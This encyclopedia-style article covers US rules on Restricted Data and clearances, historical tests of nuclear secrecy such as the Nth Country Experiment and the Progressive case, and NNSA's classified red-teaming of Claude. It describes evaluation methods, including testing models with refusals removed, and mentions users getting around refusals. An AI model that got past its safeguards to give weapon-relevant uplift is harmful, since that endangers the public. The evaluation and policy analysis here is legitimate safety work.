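# Classified nuclear and radiological knowledge in AI safeguards

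## What is secret about nuclear weapons, and who may know it

Classified nuclear knowledge is information about nuclear weapons and their materials that a government keeps secret because it would help someone build, steal or defeat a weapon. In the United States, the most sensitive part is legally classed as Restricted Data, a category Congress created in 1946 and kept in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The category now matters to companies that develop large AI models because they test new models for dangerous abilities, including the ability to help someone make a nuclear weapon. For many other dangerous subjects, a company can hire experts to assess the model's answers. But most people who know how nuclear weapons work are government employees or contractors, and they are not allowed to share that knowledge with the company.

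A proper test needs knowledge of the threat, the model, a computer that may legally hold both, and an official with the power to decide what happens next. These are rarely found in one place. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, brought several of them together when it tested Claude, Anthropic's AI model. This took a federal agency mostly for legal reasons.

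### Restricted Data

The Act defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning the design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", and adds data on producing special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and on using it to generate energy. Data leave the category only when the government declassifies them or moves them into a neighbouring category. The definition does not depend on who wrote the data down or who paid for the work, so the information is secret from the moment somebody creates it, a doctrine lawyers call "born secret". Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, a legal analysis from Princeton University, apply the doctrine equally to a government laboratory, a private firm and an undergraduate. Their undergraduate is John Aristotle Phillips, who designed a nuclear weapon on paper at Princeton in 1976, using public information. They write that the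 government classified his work.

Most American government secrets are instead classified under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets up a single system for "national security information". Under that system, information is open until an authorised official decides that it needs protection, and officials can decide this only about information that the government owns, produces or controls. A diplomatic cable is therefore secret only if someone classifies it, whereas on the born-secret reading a weapon calculation in a private notebook is secret even if nobody in government knows it exists.

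The power to decide is also much more concentrated. Many agencies can classify ordinary secrets, but the Energy Department alone can determine that information is Restricted Data, and it alone can declassify it, as the Department of Energy's *A Classification Overview of Restricted Data (RD) and Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)* (2010) explains. Nor does Restricted Data expire. Ordinary secrets can lose their protection automatically after a set number of years, while a document with Restricted Data in it stays secret until an authorised person has reviewed it. (The name describes a category and not a degree of secrecy. A Restricted Data document is also Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to the damage that its release could do.)

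The detailed rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), are milder than the slogan. Under them, new information that fits the definition is presumed secret, but only until the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification has examined it. The director considers whether releasing it would help a hostile state or terrorist group get closer to a weapon, whether it is already so well known to knowledgeable people that secrecy would look foolish, and whether publication would benefit the public. If significant doubt remains about the need for secrecy, the director cannot classify the information.

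Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information that a private party, such as an AI company, generates without a government contract. They must do so in writing and cannot delegate the decision. The Energy Department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, but it need not reveal any details.

This step is hard to reconcile with automatic secrecy. The statute may make the private notebook secret at once, with the Secretary's letter only confirming it, and the presumption about new information favours this stricter reading. Or the notebook may be unclassified until the letter exists, a reading favoured by the requirement of a written decision. The courts have not settled the matter, so a cautious company would have to plan for the stricter reading.

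Under the same rules, basic physics, chemistry and engineering are generally open, as are civilian power reactors (apart from uranium enrichment), the generic effects of nuclear weapons, and general descriptions of how nuclear materials are produced. Detailed designs of nuclear explosives and details of the critical steps in producing nuclear materials are generally secret. The general account of a subject is therefore often open while its working details are secret. A conversation with an AI model can move from open to secret information within a few questions, and a reader without access to the secret information could not tell which answer first revealed it.

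Facts that are individually unclassified can also become classified when combined. The Code of Federal Regulations lets a trained official classify a statement because of how it combines unclassified facts, or a large collection because its selection and completeness add something the separate pieces lack. Language models are good at combining scattered facts. A blog post at Canisius University about military secrets generally warns that a model may draw on several documents to infer something no human had noticed.

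Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, a person who holds Restricted Data, "lawfully or unlawfully", and passes it on in order to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage can go to prison for life. If the person only had reason to believe the data would be used for either purpose, the maximum is ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data* makes it a separate offence for present and former employees and contractors of federal agencies to knowingly give Restricted Data to an unauthorised person. This offence does not require intent to harm, and it would seem to cover an AI company with a federal contract. The U.S. Code also makes it national policy to permit and encourage the spread of technical information about atomic energy.

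The statute has kept the same basic structure for seventy years, but the rules under it nearly got an expiry date in 2026. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a deregulation measure from May, would have ended them after five years unless the Secretary extended them. According to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), the department withdrew the measure on 9 July after adverse comments, but a parallel proposal with the same goal remained under consideration.

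### Clearance and need to know

A security clearance is a finding that a person is eligible to see a particular type of classified information, but it does not entitle the holder to see all of it. Under *Access to Classified Information*, the governing executive order of 1995, an agency must find the person eligible after a background investigation, and the person must sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need-to-know", meaning that their current work requires that particular information.

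The Department of Energy has its own names for clearances because it grants access to Restricted Data and nuclear material. The higher of its two main clearances, Q, corresponds roughly to a Top Secret clearance elsewhere. Before seeing any Restricted Data, a person must also be trained to recognise and protect it. The department divides weapon data into numbered "Sigma" categories, each with its own permissions. A Q clearance alone does not give access to Sigma 20, which covers sensitive information on improvised nuclear devices, the crude weapons that a terrorist group might try to build.

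Besides a clearance, an engineer needs a reason to see the specific information, an approved room to read it in and an approved computer to work on. So a company cannot solve its problem just by clearing one engineer. Even an engineer with a Q clearance may not type a secret question into the company's ordinary cloud account.

### NNSA and the weapons laboratories

NNSA has been a semi-independent agency inside the Energy Department since 2000. It maintains the American nuclear stockpile, provides reactors for Navy ships, helps other countries secure their nuclear material and keeps teams ready for nuclear emergencies. Three national laboratories hold much of the technical knowledge behind this work. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia engineers most of the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. Contractors run all three for the government, so the scientist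 best able to judge a model's answers is usually a contractor's employee with a Q clearance. That scientist can help an AI company only if NNSA arranges it.

Within NNSA, the Office of Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation handles work on nuclear terrorism. Its specialists study what a terrorist group, or a state without an arsenal, might be able to build. The office also runs the Nuclear Emergency Support Team, whose job includes finding and disabling a device. A designer of modern American warheads, by contrast, works with excellent materials, a large staff and decades of test data, and may have spent little time on the improvised devices a small group could build without them. AI companies mostly want to know what such a group could do, so only a fraction of the people with Q clearances can answer their questions with authority.

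### Nuclear and radiological threats

Developers usually test for nuclear and radiological risks under one heading, often together with chemical and biological ones, but nuclear and radiological risks have rather little in common. A nuclear weapon releases energy through a chain reaction. It requires a working design and special nuclear material, which is very hard to produce and which states guard closely. Lack of this material, which a chatbot cannot supply, has always been a large part of the protection against nuclear terrorism.

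A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material, or exposes people to it, without a nuclear chain reaction. Its likely effects are contamination, fear, illness and an expensive clean-up, on a far smaller scale than those of a nuclear explosion. The material can come from civilian facilities. Hospitals use strong radioactive sources for treatment, industry uses them to inspect welds and sterilise equipment, and universities use them in research.

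Knowledge about these sources is scattered for the same reason. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the states that share its work license the owners. Manufacturers know how they built the sources, hospital physicists know how to work near them, and police and intelligence agencies know about thefts and plots. Another part of NNSA helps owners protect the sources or replace them with other technology. Thousands of people need this knowledge to do their jobs safely, and few of them hold a clearance.

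Little radiological knowledge fits the definition of Restricted Data either. Most radioactive sources contain no special nuclear material, and a device that only scatters a source does not depend on the weapon designs that the Act was written to protect. Information that concerns only public or worker safety is generally unclassified under the regulation. The secrets that remain tend to be ordinary national security information. The Department of Energy's *Understanding Classification* (2012), a booklet for newly cleared staff, gives the safeguarding of nuclear materials and the vulnerabilities of installations as examples. A company without clearances could therefore hire a radiation-safety specialist and build a respectable test of radiological knowledge. It would still lack the government's view of which plots are realistic, and it would have to work harder to show that a model adds anything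 to the large amount of public information.

### How developers test, and where secrecy gets in the way

In the cheapest test, specialists write questions on the dangerous subject, the developer puts them to the model, and someone checks the replies against an answer key. This is quick and lets testers compare models, but it measures performance on an exam rather than on a project. In expert red-teaming, a specialist talks with the model at length, sometimes hiding the purpose, and judges whether its replies would help a real weapon effort. Testers often use a version of the model without its trained refusals, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model knew the answer.

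An uplift comparison measures the difference the model makes. One group works on a task with a search engine and a library, a second group also has the model, and graders mark the results without knowing which group produced them. If the second group completes 60 per cent of the steps and the first completes 50, the uplift is ten percentage points. A model that scores well on exams may show no uplift if people could have found the same material by searching.

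All of these methods need someone who can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Suppose a company with no cleared staff wants a test of a hundred hard questions on nuclear weapon design. Its physicists can write good questions from textbooks, but they do not know which technical obstacles would stop a real group, because the government protects that information. The test may therefore measure university physics instead. If the physicists guess well, a question that combines public facts in a revealing way might itself be Restricted Data.

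The company also needs a correct key, but open sources on the hard points are patchy and sometimes wrong. It might ask a retired weapon designer, who cannot help. The Code of Federal Regulations forbids anyone with access to Restricted Data to confirm or expand on the technical accuracy of suspected Restricted Data in the open literature, because a comment can do more harm than the original publication. The Department of Energy tells its own staff to say "nothing" about apparently classified information in a newspaper or on the internet, and the fact that the information is there is itself classified.

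Secrecy also limits how the model's replies can be graded. A cleared expert who reviews them for the company is not allowed to mark any of them correct. Marking only the mistakes would implicitly confirm the unmarked replies. Uncleared graders can check the textbook physics and whether a reply is coherent, but beyond that they are guessing. They may mistake fluent nonsense for a serious danger, or overlook a dull paragraph that would alarm a weapon designer.

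The government can write the questions and grade the answers itself, but the questions are then secret, and the company may not put them on its own servers. So the model has to run on a computer that the government has approved for classified work, and the company must therefore trust the government or a cloud provider with a copy of the model, its most valuable property.

The results may be secret too. A list of the secret questions that a model answered correctly is effectively a list of secrets, and even a summary could show an adversary which topics to probe. Federal rules already provide for findings that turn out to be classified. Under a grant rule for health studies, reproduced by FindLaw, a researcher who suspects that a finding is classified may show it only to the Director of the Office of Classification, not even to the researcher's usual contacts at the Energy Department. Where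 an agency finds no existing guidance, the regulation requires it to protect the information as at least Secret while it waits for a decision. The Office of Classification has 90 days to report a new determination. AI companies often replace their leading models within months, so the determination could arrive after the model in question has been replaced.

If the model does badly on the test, the company's engineers need to know what went wrong in order to fix it. If they may be told only that it failed, they can either hold the model back or block the whole subject, which would shut out students, historians and reactor engineers as well as the people they meant to stop.

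### Could a model be Restricted Data?

Secrecy rules may apply to the model as well as the test. No court or agency has published a decision that settles this question, so what follows is legal analysis.

Zhang and Henderson argue that a model which gives instructions for a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it pieced them together from public sources. They rely on the *Progressive* case of 1979, in which a judge temporarily blocked a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its writer had compiled from open material. They add that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine a model's outputs, and that the Attorney General can ask a court to stop a violation before it happens.

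They go further for models whose weights (the numbers learned in training that make the model work) anyone can download. If training has encoded nuclear secrets in the weights and the public can extract those secrets, the weights, or some part of them, might be secret from that moment. They think that with a closed model behind a working filter, perhaps only the outputs would be secret.

The regulation gives the argument about weights some support. It counts anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information as classified matter, and a file that produces a secret design on request seems to fit. The distinction between open and closed models is less convincing, because if the weights contain a secret, they contain it with or without a filter. The filter affects whether the company communicates the secret, which is what the criminal provision is about.

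A bigger difficulty is that the regulation requires a written decision for private information. On the looser reading of that rule, a company's weights and outputs would be unclassified until the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy ruled otherwise. Intent is also a difficulty, because a prosecutor would have to show at least reason to believe that the data "will be utilized" to injure the United States or to benefit a foreign nation. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a developer's own public warnings might help show this, and quote Anthropic's October 2024 statement that models had come substantially closer to posing such risks. This looks like the weakest step in the argument, because a general warning about future models is not knowledge about a particular answer. If it counted as such, companies that published their worries would carry more legal risk than those that kept quiet. A defendant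 would presumably also raise the First Amendment.

If the Atomic Energy Act does cover AI models, it may also preempt state law on them. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers liable for mass-casualty harms, including nuclear ones. Zhang and Henderson note that the Act has no clause preserving state law on nuclear information, so federal authority over that information could already be exclusive.

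The regulation does impose one duty that could affect a developer without any prosecution. Anyone who generates or possesses material that potentially contains Restricted Data, and means to publish it, must first have the Energy Department review it. Read literally, that would cover a company that suspects the weights it plans to release contain nuclear secrets. But the procedure assumes a document that a trained person can read from beginning to end, which nobody can do with a file of weights. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds and a clear route to an evaluation. They observe that the largest laboratories may be able to manage with private conversations in Washington, but smaller developers that reach the same capability will need a formal process.

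## Two historical tests of how much secrecy protects

How much the secrecy rules protect depends on how far an outsider could get without the secrets. Two American episodes give some evidence of this. In the 1960s, a weapons laboratory asked young physicists to design a nuclear weapon from public sources. The *Progressive* case of 1979 concerned a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb.

### The Nth Country Experiment

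By 1960 four countries had nuclear weapons, and American analysts had begun to worry about the "Nth country", whichever state would get them next. In the spring of 1964 the laboratory at Livermore set out to see how hard the design work would be for such a state. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), it wanted to know what a few capable physicists unfamiliar with nuclear weapons could do with only unclassified technology.

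The fullest public account comes from the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that obtains and publishes government records. The first two participants, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, had just finished their doctorates. A third new PhD, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year for a regular job at the laboratory. They worked part-time, and the project took three years instead of the one the laboratory had planned.

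The rules required the physicists to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield, meaning that a small number of such weapons would change a small nation's foreign relations. The physicists could read anything in the open literature, run calculations on the laboratory's computers and ask for unclassified technical help. They could not consult classified information, and they could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because the managers worried that an experienced designer might give something away through facial expressions. All three nevertheless held Q clearances, since any weapon design they produced would be classified from the moment they created it.

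Dobson and Selden finished their final draft in December 1966, and a "hypothetical test" of the design followed in April 1967. They then briefed the CIA, the State Department, Los Alamos and others. They didn't learn whether the design would have worked until after their final briefing at Livermore. James Frank, the veteran weapon designer who edited the project's summary report, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the Hiroshima explosion.

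Outsiders cannot check that verdict. The Energy Department partly declassified the summary report in 1995, but its reviewers removed the main conclusions, including those on whether the design was practicable, and even the bibliography, which listed publications anyone could have read. The released text does show that the designers considered their fission weapon credible without a test but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. Frank told his audiences that the only unclassified facts about the experiment were that the physicists had used only open sources and that they had succeeded. When someone later requested the full report under the Freedom of Information Act, NNSA replied, in correspondence published by MuckRock, that it had found the document but that a declassification review would take "quite a long time".

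The experiment does not show that any bright student could build a bomb, though people sometimes cite it as proof. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists would have succeeded, Frank suggested not. These three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and the laboratory had picked them for their ability to do independent research. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists did not, and they could use two decades of published work on related subjects.

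The participants also did not make anything. The experiment assumed that the Nth country had laboratories, explosives plants and workshops. In an appendix on costs, the main expense is the nuclear material, at about $60 million (in 1960s money) to build the plants and $10 million a year to run them, including pay for several hundred people. Decades later, Selden, who had gone on to a career in weapons work, thought a terrorist group could build a weapon, but only if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources.

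The physicists in the experiment also weren't working for a real organisation with a budget and an impatient government. They chose the harder of the two approaches the United States had used in 1945, partly because it had more potential for development and partly because the problem appealed to them more. Two reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, called this a logical choice for a scientist but said the Nth country's rulers might care more about quick results.

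This was a single trial with unusually able people, and the laboratory assessed the result itself. It is still good evidence that by the mid-1960s classification no longer prevented such people from producing a workable fission design. It provides almost no evidence about whether they could have built the weapon.

### The Progressive case

The Livermore physicists had not designed a hydrogen bomb. In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, commissioned Howard Morland, a freelance writer, to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. He pieced together an account of how the hydrogen bomb works from published material and filled the gaps with conjecture. During his research, he persuaded a congressman, Ronald Dellums, to submit questions about plutonium production to the Energy Department, which classified the questions.

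The article was called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Morland wanted ordinary citizens to have informed opinions about nuclear weapons, and his editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that secrecy did not keep the country safe. In February 1979 the magazine sent a copy to the Energy Department and asked it to check the article's technical accuracy. The department replied that a significant part of the article was Secret Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite that part. The magazine declined, and the government sued on 8 March.

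The hearings were partly closed. Morland and the editors refused security clearances because the nondisclosure agreements would have restricted what they could write afterwards. Their lawyers accepted clearances and attended the closed sessions, but could not tell their clients what they had heard, including the detailed reasons why the article was secret.

The magazine argued that any diligent reader could find the same information. The government conceded that some of it was public, but argued that the article also had an unpublished core, and that public facts could become dangerous when combined. *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), the trial judge's opinion, sided with the government on both points. Warren found ideas in the article that he could not find in public sources. He also gave weight to the skill it had taken to write, since Morland had to recognise which information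 was relevant, and to ask the right questions or guess correctly.

Robert Warren worried that the article might save time for a medium-sized country that already had the necessary industry, by helping it "to by-pass blind alleys". As an example, he cited a French team in the late 1930s that had neglected a seemingly elementary idea in its equations, an oversight that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb requires a large, sophisticated industry and a body of resourceful scientists.

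He then compared the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war, and only the first mistake could be corrected later. He offered the two sides mediation before a panel that would include weapons scientists and journalists. The offer did not lead to a settlement, and on 26 March he granted a preliminary injunction, to his knowledge the first American order of its kind against a publication.

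This reasoning would justify stopping almost any article with a small chance of contributing to a catastrophe, so much depends on his factual finding that the key ideas were not already public. He based that finding on affidavits from eminent physicists who contradicted one another. He had considered appointing independent experts but decided they would only add more opinions.

The finding did not hold up for long, because other people independently published similar information while the appeal was pending, and the government dropped the case as moot. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal without an opinion on 1 October in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). The magazine printed the article in November.

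No higher court has ruled on whether the government may suppress Restricted Data that a private person works out alone. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for decisions on classification. That seems to overstate the weight of a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, which no other court has to follow, although a government lawyer would certainly cite it.

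The lawsuit probably also did some of the damage it was meant to prevent. In *Knowing Machines*, an essay collection on the sociology of technology, MacKenzie argues that it drew attention to Morland's inferences and in effect confirmed some of them. The suit also turned collecting such information into a libertarian cause. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos because officials had declassified it by mistake.

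### The argument from tacit knowledge

In its case against the magazine, the government assumed that the dangerous part of weapon knowledge can be written down. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that much of it cannot. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and by working beside others who have it. Riding a bicycle is the usual example of tacit knowledge. If weapon design depends on tacit knowledge and the last designers retire without successors, a later generation would have to reinvent the weapon even if it had the old documents. Disarmament researchers still use this idea. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the conditions for making disarmament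 hard to reverse.

MacKenzie and Spinardi offer three kinds of evidence. The first is the history of wartime Los Alamos, where physicists expected the design to be easy once they had the material. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of the argument, describes how the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join because the job would be too simple. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff. The second is interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of the weapons laboratories. MacKenzie and Spinardi had no clearances and discussed only unclassified matters. The designers insisted that their computer programs did not replace human judgement. The third is the record of other countries. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of an American bomb, and Soviet scientists who set out to copy it took slightly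 longer than the Americans had taken to invent it.

The two sociologists themselves say that none of this is conclusive. The Soviet Union had to build an entire plutonium industry in a country wrecked by war, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. Designers facing the end of nuclear testing also had some reason to tell visitors that experience like theirs was irreplaceable.

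*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article by Dennis in the CIA's journal, provides a cleaner comparison. When Livermore opened in 1952 as a second American weapons laboratory, its designers had all the written knowledge of Los Alamos. Their first two tests failed, and one explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. The new laboratory had also insisted on unfamiliar designs, so inexperience was not the only cause. Dennis concludes that missing tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, costlier and more prone to early failure, but does not stop it.

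The Nth Country Experiment is compatible with MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, even though three people with no weapons experience produced a design that experts believed would work. The participants' doctorates had already given them plenty of tacit skill in physics, and the experiment ended before workshop skill would have mattered. They also depended on experienced designers to tell them whether they had succeeded. Frank told his audiences that official blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that understanding was much harder to transfer.

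The *Progressive* case fits the argument better. Warren feared that an article would speed up a country that already had the scientists and the industry, which implies that text alone is not enough. If tacit knowledge matters as much as MacKenzie and Spinardi think, the article would have saved such a country less time than he supposed, because its scientists would still have had to try approaches that failed in the workshop.

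MacKenzie and Spinardi also make two concessions that matter more for AI than for disarmament. They accept that a newcomer can pick up relevant skills from civilian nuclear power or conventional military work. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) finds that successful nuclear states almost always relied on their own scientists, many of whom had trained abroad, often in civil programmes. MacKenzie and Spinardi also cannot rule out that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device fairly quickly. Their argument is therefore weakest in the case that most concerns AI companies, because a small group would want that kind of device.

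### Can software and tutoring replace the skill?

Tacit knowledge does not always stay tacit. Dennis describes a standard method for copying DNA that at first worked only in laboratories with one specially gifted technician. Manufacturers later built the skill into a machine, and laboratories now buy the machine and train people to use it. Documentation can have a similar effect. Carrigan reports that Iranian engineers lost many centrifuges before they traced the cause to a small habit of the assembly workers. She gives the cause in a sentence, so anyone can now read what probably took the engineers weeks to learn.

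Weapons programmes have had less success buying skill. Iraq bought advanced equipment but still needed time to learn to operate it. According to news reports, China gave Pakistan a bomb blueprint and enriched uranium, but Dennis thinks this hardly speeded up Pakistan's programme.

Simulation has a different limit, because a newcomer with a powerful computer has no record of real explosions to check its results against. The American simulation programs are trustworthy because the laboratories checked them against real explosions, and Dennis reports that between 10 and 30 per cent of all US nuclear tests were for checking the programs rather than a particular weapon. Even with their test record, the laboratories need roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapon designer.

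Of the points in the reply, patient tutoring bears most directly on AI models and has the least historical evidence. Scientists have traditionally passed on tacit skill in person, by moving between laboratories. When the physicist Merle Tuve wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, he brought in a graduate of the Berkeley group that had invented it, even though the group had published many papers. A language model is trained on papers like these but has no experience of building the machine. It could still answer a beginner's questions at any hour, notice mistakes in a calculation and suggest what to try next, which is a good part of what a human tutor does.

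The Livermore physicists had no such help, because the laboratory deliberately withheld it. They would surely have finished sooner if the committee had been free to tell them which of their ideas were sound. A model that could reliably do this might therefore give real uplift on the design, even if it taught no hands-on skills, while one that sounded equally confident about good and bad ideas might lead them to pursue more bad ideas than they would have alone. A tester needs the committee's knowledge of which ideas were sound to tell these models apart.

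### Recognising a serious attempt

Knowing how to build a weapon is different from knowing how to recognize someone else's attempt to build one. Recognizing an attempt requires knowing which questions people ask once they have got past the textbooks, which errors come from students and which from people who have really tried, and which ordinary topics become worrying in combination. The two kinds of knowledge overlap, but a person can have a fair amount of one without the other. The Livermore physicists had a workable design, but the laboratory deliberately kept them from learning which of their steps had made their supervisors nervous.

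The government's behaviour in both the experiment and the lawsuit suggests that it regarded recognition as sensitive too, although neither set out to study it. It withheld a reading list of only public documents, presumably because the selection would show a newcomer what mattered. It classified Dellums's questions, although questions do not state their answers. Livermore's managers treated even a surprised expression as a possible leak. Warren likewise cited Morland's ability to pick out the relevant facts as a reason for restraining him, whether or not any single fact was new.

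This knowledge is also harder to get from published sources. Published science is mostly about what worked, but someone watching for a serious attempt needs to know which plausible ideas fail and the order in which real programmes ran into trouble. Governments have classified records of this from their own programmes, along with intelligence on other countries' programmes. A government may therefore still know things that an AI company doesn't, even where the basic design has leaked. It cannot simply share a list of warning signs, because the list would also help weapon-builders, as the results of a secret test would. They would learn from it which questions to disguise.

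Governments make this mistake too. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was enriching uranium with a 1940s method that the United States had long abandoned. Dennis writes that intelligence agencies apparently expected Iraq to start where other states had left off, and so misjudged its capabilities.

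## NNSA's tests of Claude in a Top Secret cloud

In 2024 NNSA began questioning Claude on a computer system approved for Top Secret information. Its specialists could ask about classified aspects of nuclear weapons and compare the answers with what they knew. The findings remain secret, so outsiders know mostly about how the tests were arranged.

### When the work began

Published accounts disagree on when NNSA began working with Anthropic. In May 2025 Anthropic dated its "formal partnership" with NNSA to February 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, which made the work public in November 2024, said the red-teaming began in April 2024. Anthropic gave the same month in a February 2025 post about an event for government scientists. In August 2025 Anthropic wrote that the partnership had begun "last April", which could mean April 2025, but Axios' *Anthropic,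 DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, also from August 2025, described the partnership as more than a year old.

The two sides most likely signed an agreement in February 2024 and started testing in April, after getting the model onto a classified system. Axios reported that the pilot would run through February 2025, and corrected its article because it had wrongly called this an extension. An original end date of February 2025 suggests a one-year agreement signed in February 2024, though this is only an inference from the dates.

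Anthropic also writes that NNSA staff tested Claude for a year before the two sides started building a classifier to flag suspicious nuclear conversations. A year from April 2024 would run past the end of the pilot, so either the testing continued or the company was rounding up. Axios had wondered whether the work would survive the change of administration in January 2025, and it evidently did, since Anthropic described it as continuing in May and August.

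NNSA started with Claude 3 Sonnet and went on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As far as the dates show, both were already on sale when the tests began. Anthropic had released the first in March 2024 and the second in June. NNSA's findings could therefore shape later safeguards and later models, but they came too late to hold back either of these two. (Anthropic and OpenAI signed separate agreements in August 2024 for the US AI Safety Institute to test their models before release.)

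Claude 3 Opus was the most capable Claude model that spring, so a test of Claude 3 Sonnet could have missed information that Opus could provide. The switch to Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably closed this gap, because Anthropic presented it as stronger than Claude 3 Opus. But by the end of the pilot Anthropic was launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the newest model was again ahead of the ones NNSA is known to have tested.

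### How the arrangement worked

Classified questions may not leave approved computers, so Claude had to run on approved computers for the tests. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, to give the Energy Department access to a copy of Claude in the separate data centres that AWS runs for the government's Top Secret work. This meant Anthropic didn't have to build an approved facility and could leave its model with a cloud provider it already trusted. Anthropic told Axios it believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model, one of the most capable available, in a top secret environment.

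Government experts then questioned the model. Anthropic credits NNSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories but does not name the laboratories. If the weapons laboratories took part, the testers may have included weapon designers. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, spoke for the agency when the story came out, which suggests that the part of NNSA that studies improvised devices was in charge.

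Anthropic has not described any of the test sessions. Both the questions and Claude's replies could involve Restricted Data, so the record had to stay on the classified system. After the tests, NNSA gave Anthropic what the company calls "high-level metrics and guidance".

These accounts don't specify whether NNSA had a version of Claude without its trained refusals. Axios wrote that the aim was to ensure Claude "wasn't sharing" dangerous information, which sounds like a test of the ordinary version. When Anthropic has a version without safeguards, it uses that version for its own biological tests. If NNSA had only the ordinary version, a reassuring result would show only that Claude had not helped these testers. A user who later got around the refusals might still have received dangerous answers.

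The accounts also differ on the purpose of the work. Anthropic wrote that it was to find out how language models might contribute to nuclear security risks or help to address them. In August 2025 Axios described the aim as finding ways to use Claude safely in top secret environments. The same cloud can serve both purposes, but the parties' interests differ between them. A week before the pilot became public, Anthropic had launched a partnership with AWS and Palantir, a data-analysis company, to offer Claude to US intelligence agencies. NNSA was therefore testing a product that other parts of the US government might buy, and Anthropic was gaining experience with Top Secret systems that would help it sell Claude to them. This is a reason to want results that a third party can check, though it doesn't show that the test was lenient.

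### What each side could see

NNSA's experts knew which of Claude's replies to their questions were right. They could not see what ordinary users were asking, because Anthropic had to protect its users' data. They might therefore discover that Claude would answer a dangerous question, but not whether any user had ever asked it.

Anthropic could see its users' conversations, subject to its own privacy rules, and it knew how it had trained the model. But by its own account, it received only summary information about the tests. If Claude gave a dangerous reply to an innocent-looking question, NNSA might tell the company only that the model had behaved worryingly in some broad area and advise more caution there. Without the question, Anthropic's engineers could not reproduce the failure. After changing the model, they would have to ask NNSA to repeat the test to find out whether the change had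 worked.

The people who decide on a release would have had the same difficulty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a procedure in which technical teams report on the model's dangerous abilities, another team criticises the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide which safeguards the model needs. Anthropic names technical teams for biology, cyberattacks and AI "takeoff", but no nuclear team. On nuclear weapons, the critics and the chief executive would have NNSA's metrics and advice but no transcripts to check them against.

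This also limits what Anthropic could pass on to others. It told Axios in November 2024 that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. In May 2025 it wrote that it shared its "complete assessment" of dangerous weapons knowledge with its outside testing partners. Neither the findings nor the assessment could contain more about nuclear weapons than NNSA had released to the company.

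### What the system cards disclose

With each major model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 has more than a hundred pages but only one paragraph on nuclear and radiological tests. In that paragraph, Anthropic states that it runs no such tests itself and that NNSA evaluates its models. It also states that it does not publish the results, which inform safety measures that it develops with NNSA. To protect sensitive nuclear information, NNSA shares only high-level metrics and guidance. The paragraph contains nothing specific to the two new models, not even a statement that NNSA tested them before their release.

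The biological tests in the same card take up some twelve pages. In one of them, small groups had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only basic internet resources scored 25 per cent on average, and people who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 would add significant risk. It thought the result was too close to the lower limit to rule out danger, and partly for this reason released the model with stronger safeguards. A reader can object that groups of eight to ten people are too small, or that the 2.8 limit is arbitrary. The nuclear paragraph gives no sample sizes or limits that a reader could dispute in this way, although the policy threshold behind those safeguards also covered nuclear and radiological weapons.

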